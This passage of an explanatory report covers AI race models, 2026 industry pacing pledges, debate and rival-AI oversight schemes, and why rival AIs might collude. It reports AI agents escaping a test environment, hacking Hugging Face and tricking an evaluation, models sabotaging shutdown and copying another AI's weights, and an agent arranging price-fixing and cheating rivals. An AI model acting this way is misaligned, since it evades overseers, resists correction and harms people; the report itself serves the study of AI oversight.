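In the setup so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly speeds up can race for the whole lag before its rival reacts, and by then it has a lead it can keep.

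The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on how much the firms fear a disaster. With the numbers in the table, the formula gives a limit of about four periods at a hazard of 0.10. At 0.06, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is only about 0.7 periods, or eight months if a period is a year. Openness matters most when the hazard is between the lower cutoff and the level at which pacing can survive any lag. Below the lower cutoff, no amount of openness will produce pacing.

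A company that withholds a dangerous model protects its customers, but it also hides its progress from competitors. As companies withhold more of these models, each finds it harder to check that the others are holding back.

The model assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. That looks too optimistic for AI that might escape from its developer's computers. If systems are already dangerous before release, a firm that cheats takes on the risk sooner, which makes cheating less tempting but also exposes everyone else to a danger they cannot see.

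Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company. In earlier models of one-off races, such openness could help or hurt safety, since a developer that discovers a close rival may cut its precautions. When firms can respond to each other over time, openness also helps by making it less profitable to speed up in secret.

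### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan asks how much slower AI labs would go if they acted together, and what stops them from doing so. In the calibrated model described earlier, three racing labs take 18 months to get from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe.

| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
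|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06%, two respond | 35% at the other two | about 20 months for those two | 57% |
| All follow a common rule that allows a 12-month delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs race, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow the common rule that is best for the labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

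The best common rule is less of a near-total halt than it looks, because Gan assumes that each lab's computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of that power would be more than all the lab had at the start. Much of the rule's benefit comes from letting safety knowledge build up before the most capable systems arrive.

Gan explains the difference between racing and coordination by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over time) before a lab accepts it. Labs acting together would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which just makes up for receiving their profits later. A racing lab would need 8.3 points. Of the extra 8 points, 0.5 arise because a lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, since the other two labs bear the rest. The remaining 7.5 arise because each month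 of delay makes the lab less likely to win commercial leadership.

These figures, in which the contest looks like almost the whole problem, depend on how Gan sets up the calculation. Gan assumes that racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research, and then makes the contest strong enough to explain it. The contest's share of the difference in catastrophe risk also depends on whether one removes it before or after the other cause, which is that labs ignore most of the danger. The order matters because each cause makes the other worse, since a lab that ignores most of the danger has more reason to compete for the prize. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and coordination, but removing it second closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

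A lab that slows down alone achieves little by comparison. If it slows to the level the best common rule would set, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety gain it would get if all three slowed. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Gan also finds that labs would choose to slow to the coordinated pace without a common rule if every lab published its capability discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would endanger all the others as well as itself. In practice, publication would fall short of this because labs would delay releases or keep some research private, and the discoveries would also reach foreign competitors.

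### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no lab can risk slowing down alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint but each gains by racing whatever the other does.

Fudenberg and Koh's results give another reason for doubt. When the hazard is low, the firms prefer that both race, so they face no dilemma, although the public might well object. When the hazard is in the middle range, each firm prefers to hold back if the other will too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all stay at their posts. Each would rather cooperate, but may leave to chase a hare if he doubts the others.

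Firms face a true dilemma when they cannot detect a rival's speed-up in time to respond. At a hazard of 0.06 and a lag of one year, both firms in the earlier example would gain from pacing, but each could gain more by secretly speeding up. The labs in Gan's model face a dilemma for a similar reason, because each sets its research share permanently and cannot respond if a rival speeds up. Gan acknowledges that visible leads and changing strategies could alter the result.

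Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need a binding rule or different incentives to slow down together, while companies in an assurance game may need only good evidence about what their competitors are doing and some reason to believe that the others want to slow down too. No one knows which game the leading AI companies are in, because that depends on how dangerous they believe their systems are.

### Language models in a simulated race

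In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the race between AI companies as a game. They had language models play the companies and compared the models' choices with published data from Domingos and Han's earlier experiment on people.

In each round of the two-player game, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe adds 1 unit of progress and Unsafe adds 1.5. Unsafe also pays more immediately, whatever the other company does:

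| Own choice | Payoff if the rival plays Safe | Payoff if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company with the most progress wins 100 points, or the two split them if they tie. The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe.

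Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60%. Two companies that always play Safe get 59 points each, while two that always play Unsafe can expect about 27 each. But a company that plays Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival wins the whole prize and can expect about 103. A company can therefore gain a lot by cheating a little, unless its rival notices and retaliates.

Pham and colleagues found large differences between models over the first five rounds:

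| Player | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People, in the earlier experiment | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The averages don't show how differently the players made decisions. When Pham and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the state of the race, the best predictor for people and for Claude Sonnet 5 was the opponent's previous move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap in progress, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. People also varied far more among themselves. The researchers found eleven common patterns of play, although about 13% of the players' sequences of moves fitted none of them. People appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

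A theoretical model of how strategies spread through a population predicts Unsafe play about 99% of the time at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle risk and 2% at the highest. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did not follow this pattern. It never played Unsafe at any level of risk when the researchers presented the game as a technology race, but it did so up to about a third of the time when they used other stories with the same rules. Adding a third, fourth or fifth player to games between OpenAI models had no consistent effect.

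Pham and colleagues are cautious about interpreting these choices as strategic. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B's understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the other models, which may have understood the game better.

The experiment provides little evidence about restraint when a catastrophe would harm everyone, because a setback in this game hurts only the company that suffers it, and a careful player is safe even if it loses. It does show that companies relying on AI advice about when to race could get quite different advice depending on which model they ask and how they describe the problem.

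### What companies said and did in 2026

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. By mid-September, the statement had 1,386 signatures.

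OpenAI endorsed the idea in similarly conditional terms. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as saying that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

Amodei (2026) went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that it is time to slow down because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. An extra year or two of alignment work, he writes, could now greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their systems safe, and having outsiders confirm that they have done so, while training and technical progress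 continue.

His plan has three steps:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as some banks do with government supervisors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei says some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, so the limits on speed remain a proposal.

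Two of his competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. President Trump, by contrast, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the episode a rare moment of agreement between the major labs but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

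Public support of this kind is easy to give, but it may still be useful. In an assurance game, a company needs to know that its rivals would also prefer to slow down, and several of them had now said so. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same statements would change nothing, because even a company that planned to keep racing would want its competitors to slow down.

The companies' next joint step left speed out altogether. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The signatories promised four layers of protection:

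- internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though its text says governments might later turn the steps into law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

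The promises were given deadlines in early December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies would hire external auditors by December 31, and that control standards and board reviews were due in January.

Gan predicts that the Accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much from speeding up. The audits could lower the risk somewhat by getting labs to do more safety work. But even with the 25% safety share mentioned earlier, racing labs would have a 54% chance of catastrophe, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. The model does not cover how well the audits themselves would work, so the audits might prevent some accidents that it leaves out.

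Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that audits could also help by showing each company what its rivals are developing. But the Accord does not require companies to publish the results. An auditor who reports only to a company's own board may make that company safer, but gives its competitors no evidence that it is holding back. The evaluators Amodei proposes would be more useful here if they could tell outsiders how capable a company's internal models are, as well as whether it is keeping its safety promises.

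By early December, the heads of several rival companies had said that AI development should slow down, and the companies had agreed to inspections. But nothing in the July statement, Anthropic's commitment or the Accord required any of them to slow down.

### China and the protection of incumbents

Many people who oppose a slowdown argue that somebody else would simply take the lead. Fudenberg and Koh list the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have made versions of this argument. They often have China in mind. Amodei shares the concern, writing that refusing to build AI could simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He believes that companies in democratic countries could pace themselves without giving up the American lead, but accepts that an agreement with authoritarian governments would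 be hard to verify.

If the follower advances at a constant speed, a country that is one year ahead can pause for a year before its rival catches up, or go at half speed for two. Either way, it gains one extra year. It would gain more if the follower relied on copying the leader, because the follower would then slow down too. The argument about China is therefore a weak objection to a short slowdown by a country with a clear lead, but a much stronger objection to a long one.

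Once the rival has caught up, what happens next depends on whether it also wants to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms. If so, China would have its own reasons to slow down, as long as its leaders considered the danger high enough and could see what American companies were doing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which makes this more plausible. Some proposals would back an agreement with threats to sabotage a rival's data centers instead of relying on goodwill.

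Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. In both models, firms do profit more from a slowdown that works than from racing. In Gan's model, labs also race harder when there are more of them, so safety advocates and incumbents share an interest in keeping newcomers out. Neither model can show whether the public would benefit overall, since neither includes customers who pay higher prices or wait longer for better products.

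Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making agreements of this kind. Gan reports that even the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, although its commitments do not address the speed of development. Gan would distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices and output, but does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

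The design of a slowdown also affects how much it protects incumbents. If a rule gives every company the same research speed, a company that starts behind can never catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, a company that is behind races until it catches up with the leader, since only the leading system creates the danger. Limiting how far companies may advance beyond what safety research can handle would therefore be fairer to newcomers than limiting their speed.

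## Using rival AIs to check one another

People may come to rely on AI work that they cannot do or fully understand themselves. If a single superintelligent system designs a new power grid, engineers may have little evidence that the design is safe beyond the system's own explanation. If several such systems exist, the engineers can ask the others to look for flaws. This is probably the best reason to expect several systems to be easier to control than one.

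The idea works like this:

1. People give a task to one system.
2. They show the result to other systems, which have different goals or instructions, and offer a reward for each real flaw.
3. A system that finds an error or a deception earns the reward by reporting it and gets nothing for keeping quiet.
4. The first system can answer the criticism, and it loses its own reward if the answer fails.
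5. People judge only the point still in dispute, which should be much easier than judging the whole design.
6. The first system can expect all this, so it does better to give an honest answer from the start.

Each system has to value the reward more than whatever it could gain by staying silent, but it doesn't have to care about people.

Extra critics can make deception very risky. Suppose each of ten critics has an independent 30% chance of noticing and reporting a lie. The chance that the lie gets past all ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. If the ten critics are copies that notice and miss the same things, the chance is still 70%. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organization would probably put less effort into looking for flaws in its AI than a whole ecosystem would. It notes that the public has often found problems in released models that the developers' testers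 had missed.

### Many specialized systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could safely use superintelligent systems to work on hard questions, including questions about AI safety, without trusting any single system. The usual objection is that systems meant to compete or check one another would instead collude at people's expense. Drexler replies that collusion is easy under some conditions and hard under others, and that designers can choose the conditions.

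| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| It works even if some refuse to join | A single defector ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | They have different histories and opposed objectives |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They decide repeatedly and can observe one another | Each makes one-off decisions that others can hardly observe |
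| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

He also argues that the conditions on the right are good engineering. Anyone who wants reliable answers has reason to get proposals from several different systems and to have others criticize them.

In a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he applies the same approach to large projects. Some AI systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find problems with them. People choose a plan, specialized agents compete to carry out parts of it, and other systems report on budgets and milestones. He compares this to how human organizations already work. The idea predates the report, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it around 1990.

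The claim requires only that some arrangements resist collusion, so one failure does not refute it. However, developers would have to choose the safer arrangements and keep to them even when others were more profitable. Companies already sell AI agents that work for hours, remember earlier events and send one another messages, all of which can make collusion easier. Leading models also learn from much of the same text, which makes them more alike. Some critics go further and expect sufficiently intelligent systems to find a way to cooperate under any arrangement.

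The proposal doesn't require rival companies, since one developer could train both the system that proposes a plan and the systems that criticize it. Rival developers can still help by supplying systems with different training, and they have a commercial reason to publicize flaws in a competitor's product. But the argument supports competition between AI systems much more clearly than it supports a race between developers.

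### Debate before a human judge

The simplest version of the idea uses two AIs. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue in front of a human judge. Both systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one system wins, the other loses.

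The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It also assumes that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The board game Go shows why this might be true. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score if two champions play on from that position to the end.

Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example of how debate can reduce a large question to one a judge can check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2 to the 30th power, which is about a billion. A judge could not check every number in that range. If Bob disputes the total, Alice must say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these figures must be false too, and Bob disputes that one. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat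 the process. After 30 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice's original total was true, Bob cannot win.

This result has a general version in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose a judge can do only quick calculations, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. The judge can answer the questions in a class called P without help. If one AI supplies an answer and evidence for it, the judge can answer those in NP, the class of questions whose answers are quick to check. If two AIs debate perfectly, the judge can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

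Irving and colleagues stress that these results are analogies, because real debaters are not perfect and real judges make mistakes. A later theoretical paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), addresses part of this problem. It describes debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a weakness of debate called "obfuscated arguments", in which the dishonest side makes a long, complicated case that the honest side cannot refute briefly. Bob always knows which half is wrong in the prime number example, but in a long argument about economics or biology, the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step.

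### What debate experiments have found

The first experiment used handwritten digits instead of language. Two AI agents competed to convince an image classifier, which acted as the judge and saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. With six pixels, the competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59% to 89%. The agents could withhold pixels but could not alter the ones they revealed.

Experiments with debates in natural language have had mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a more consistent finding from three earlier studies: judges do worse with a single AI adviser than with a debate if the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. This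 matters for the choice between one system and several because a person who consults a single superintelligence has only one adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on human judges, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

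| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate helped people, but a single adviser did not. However, a judge who is right 58% of the time does only slightly better than a coin toss, and the debaters were far from superintelligent. People also did somewhat better on a related question that nobody had debated in front of them (51% before and 58% after), though chance could easily explain that difference. Most AI judges gained little, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline might also be due to chance.

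Variety among the judges also mattered. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

Developers could also use debate to train models, as Irving and colleagues intended. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which debate training made models less likely to earn high scores without doing what the scorer wanted. In another, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

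*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at any given gap in ability. But success rates fell in all four games as the stronger system improved, which is the most worrying result for superintelligence.

### Rival AIs as competing institutions

David Brin, a science fiction author and physicist, expects accountability to come from society as a whole instead of from a game run by one developer. He argues that free societies restrain powerful people through "reciprocal accountability", setting them against one another through courts, markets, science, elections and the press. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 essay for Wired, he proposes giving AI systems separate, verifiable identities so that others can hold them responsible, and rewarding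 those that report wrongdoing by their rivals. He compares this to how a person facing a clever, hostile lawyer can hire an equally clever one without having to become a lawyer.

The comparison works best where the client's and lawyer's interests coincide. Lawyers want to win cases, keep their licenses and attract new clients. Neither lawyer controls the court, and the judge and jury understand enough to decide the case. An AI society would need equivalents of all these, and people would have to stay in charge of the courts or at least be able to trust them. Brin's historical evidence is encouraging, but it comes from human rivals of roughly equal intelligence.

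Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, is more confident. He has argued that if somebody builds a dangerous AI, much larger and better funded groups of well-meaning people will build AI systems to stop it, similar to how police deal with criminals.

The rival AIs in Brin's proposal could all be selfish, as long as each gains by exposing the others. LeCun's police AIs, by contrast, must already be aligned with people, so his argument depends on developers being able to solve the alignment problem in most cases and needing protection only from the exceptions. It also depends on the defenders winning an open conflict, or at least acting in time.

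### What the checks depend on

Four conditions have to hold for any of these proposals to work.

For AI systems to check one another, their interests must really conflict. A zero-sum debate creates a conflict, but only over the score. Two debaters that both want something outside the game, such as less human supervision, might gain more by helping each other than by winning. Telling systems to oppose each other therefore protects humans less than a conflict between the systems' own goals would.

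Rival AIs also need similar abilities to check one another. A much weaker critic will miss a clever deception, and a much stronger one may win the argument even when it is wrong. Developers in a close race produce evenly matched systems, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes the fewest precautions when the race is close. A developer that is far ahead has more time for safety, but no outside system is able to check its own.

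People must be able to deliver the rewards. This is easy during training, because the developer controls the score. After deployment, people would have to control something the systems value, and the systems would have to expect people to keep control of it until the reward was due.

Finally, the judge has to be able to recognize the better argument. If the judge picks the honest side with probability a, an honest debater wins with probability a, and one that lies against an honest opponent wins with probability 1 − a, so honesty raises a debater's chance of winning by 2a − 1. That advantage is about 15 percentage points with the individual judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment and about 31 with the groups that voted. It would be 80 with a judge who is right 90% of the time.

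Even a judge who is right only slightly more than half the time rewards honesty on average, and thousands of rounds of training could turn that small advantage into a strong habit. But this works only if the judge's mistakes are random. If people are usually wrong about a particular subject, training rewards the AIs for lying about it.

### How well models and experts judge safety research

If people asked several AI systems how to keep a more powerful AI under control, and each system argued for its own plan, whoever judged the plans would need to recognize good safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this skill directly in August.

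Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten AI safety researchers scored them. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Models have to identify the proposal that researcher preferred.

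The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time. None of the other models did clearly better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41%.

With only 92 pairs, small differences in score mean little. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% on the test 95% of the time. Chance could therefore explain a score somewhat below 50%, or one of the 19 models reaching 60%. However, Fable 5 probably has some real skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning.

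The results are most troubling for plans to replace human judges with AI. To save human time, Irving and colleagues proposed training models to predict people's verdicts and letting them judge most debates. They thought these models could be less capable than the debaters because judging is easier than debating. On this test, models that excel at many other tasks could barely predict experts' verdicts, if at all. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

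The test is weaker evidence about human judges in a debate, because nobody argues for either proposal. It measures how well a judge does without help, so it can't show how much a good critic could help. The models also worked alone, while the researchers had talked to a colleague. When a commenter raised this on the published summary of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

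The 77% figure also somewhat overstates the experts' performance, because it covers only clear cases. Across judgments at all confidence levels, they agreed with one another 53% of the time before discussion, which is close to chance. Discussion raised agreement from 59% to 68% for judgments that the researchers were strongly confident about, but did not raise it overall. Carro and colleagues similarly found that people's judgments after a debate were more reliable when they were highly confident. Developers might therefore get better results by rewarding debaters only when the judge is sure.

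The researchers could also share a mistaken view of what makes a safety proposal promising, in which case a model with better judgment would lose points for disagreeing with them.

Models do much better when an experiment can settle the matter. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level with less than half the computing power they needed. If two AIs disagree about such a question, people can settle it by running the experiment. But no experiment can yet settle whether a safety plan would hold against a system far more capable than any that exists, so people would have to judge that from the arguments alone.

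## Why rival AIs might cooperate against humans

Every plan for having AI systems check one another assumes that at least some of them will report what they find. But AIs from different companies might fail to report each other's misbehavior because they share goals or blind spots, because silence has benefited them before, or because they have agreed not to.

The way to prevent AI systems from cooperating against humans depends on why they would cooperate. Systems can share goals and blind spots without communicating, so cutting the links between them would do nothing about those causes. A deal usually requires some way to communicate and always requires a reason to trust the other side.

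### Copies of one model

A developer that has trained one model can run thousands of copies of it. If the copies share a goal about the outside world, they have little to fight over, since a copy that wants a project to succeed doesn't mind another copy finishing it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this view. It treats instances working toward the same end as pieces of a single AI.

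If training has given a model the selfish goal of getting a high score for itself, two identical copies competing for one prize have a real conflict. Designers who set copies against each other are relying on them to have such goals.

Even selfish copies might cooperate, because they reason alike. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues model collusion between AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AIs have each seen the other break a rule, and each can report it or stay silent. With the payoffs they use, each AI gets:

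| Own choice | Other stays silent | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 | −1 |
| Report | 3 | 0 |

An AI always gets 1 more by reporting than by staying silent, so two selfish AIs should both report and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they could get if both stayed silent.

But an exact copy in exactly the same situation will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 if both stay silent and 0 if both report. If the other AI is only similar and makes the same choice with probability s, staying silent is worth 3s − 1 on average and reporting is worth 3 − 3s, so silence is better when s is above two-thirds.

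This calculation treats an AI's own choice as evidence about what the other will do. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because neither choice causes the other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that philosophers have argued at length about exact copies but discussed near-copies only informally. Whether real AI systems would reason this way probably depends on how developers train them.

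There is some evidence that agents from one developer help one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and the evaluator METR that the agents worked together to trick the evaluation, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others.

So agents built on one company's models can cooperate even when doing so appears to disadvantage them. The Hugging Face hack does not show collusion between rivals, because no competing developer's AI took part and the agents had the same aim. It also does not show hostility to people. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says that the agent did what it was asked to do and that its solution "was to cheat, basically."

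### Similar models from different developers

Competing companies train their models on much of the same text, with similar methods, and sometimes on the output of one another's models. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and measured how often they make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

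If AI critics miss the same flaws as the designer, they will sincerely approve a flawed design, which can look like a cover-up. Another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The judges could have done this without intending to protect the other models.

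Rival AIs could cooperate against human control if they all wanted less supervision, even while competing over everything else. Being misaligned in the same way does not necessarily give them a shared goal. Two AIs that each want resources for themselves, for example, are still rivals.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, tested whether models would protect other AIs from shutdown. The researchers gave seven models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tasks that would lead to another AI being shut down if done properly. The models had information about their past dealings with that AI, but nobody asked them to protect it. Some made deliberate errors to help it, tampered with the shutdown process or copied the other AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They did more to protect an AI that had been cooperative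 than one that had not.

The scenarios were invented, and the models may have been acting out a familiar kind of story. The other AI promised nothing in return, so the study does not show that the models can bargain. But it weakens the assumption that AIs will be indifferent to one another unless they have made a deal. A developer that uses one model to decide whether to retire another should probably check those decisions some other way.

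### Collusion learned through repeated play

Companies can keep prices high without discussing them. Each sees that when it cuts its price, its competitors cut theirs too, so it stops cutting. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the same logic could lead two AIs to overlook each other's misbehavior.

Suppose the two AIs in the table meet repeatedly, and each stays silent until the other reports it, after which both always report. An AI that reports now earns 3 once and nothing afterward. If the chance of another meeting is δ each time, staying silent earns an expected total of 2/(1 − δ), which is more than 3 when δ is above one-third.

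People could offer larger rewards for reporting, but these would have to exceed everything the AI expects to gain from future silence. A reward has to be worth more than 20 if the chance of meeting again is 90%, and more than 200 if it is 99%. Giving an AI a new partner for each job, and no way to recognize old ones, would make much smaller rewards sufficient. This is why Drexler prefers one-off decisions that other systems can hardly observe.

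Learning algorithms can discover such strategies on their own. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations in which simple algorithms set prices for competing sellers. Each algorithm received the previous round's prices and learned by trial and error which responses made the most money. The table shows their profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (the monopoly level).

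| Number of sellers | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 56% |

When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Cartels punish cheating members in much the same way, but nobody had programmed these algorithms to do it. The results also suggest that adding sellers makes collusion harder but doesn't necessarily end it. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which few real markets would provide.

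In a 2024 paper, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of pricing agents based on GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds. They told the agents to seek long-run profit and never mentioned collusion, but the agents still charged more than the competitive price. Adding a reminder that lower prices usually sell more units reduced the agents' profits, though not to the competitive level. Both agents ran on the same model, and that similarity may explain part of the result.

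Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machine businesses, reported a more open case in early 2026. Andon Labs had instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model persuaded its three competitors to agree on common prices, but it also cheated them by sending them to expensive suppliers.

Sellers can collude on high prices fairly easily, because each one wants more profit and can see what the others charge. AIs that wanted to hide misbehavior from people would also have to keep their signals secret, but they would have much more to gain.

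### Agreements that AIs could verify

Tacit collusion depends on the players expecting to meet again. A takeover attempt might happen only once, and each AI would then have reason to betray the others at the last moment. Game theorists have found a way around this problem when the players are computer programs.

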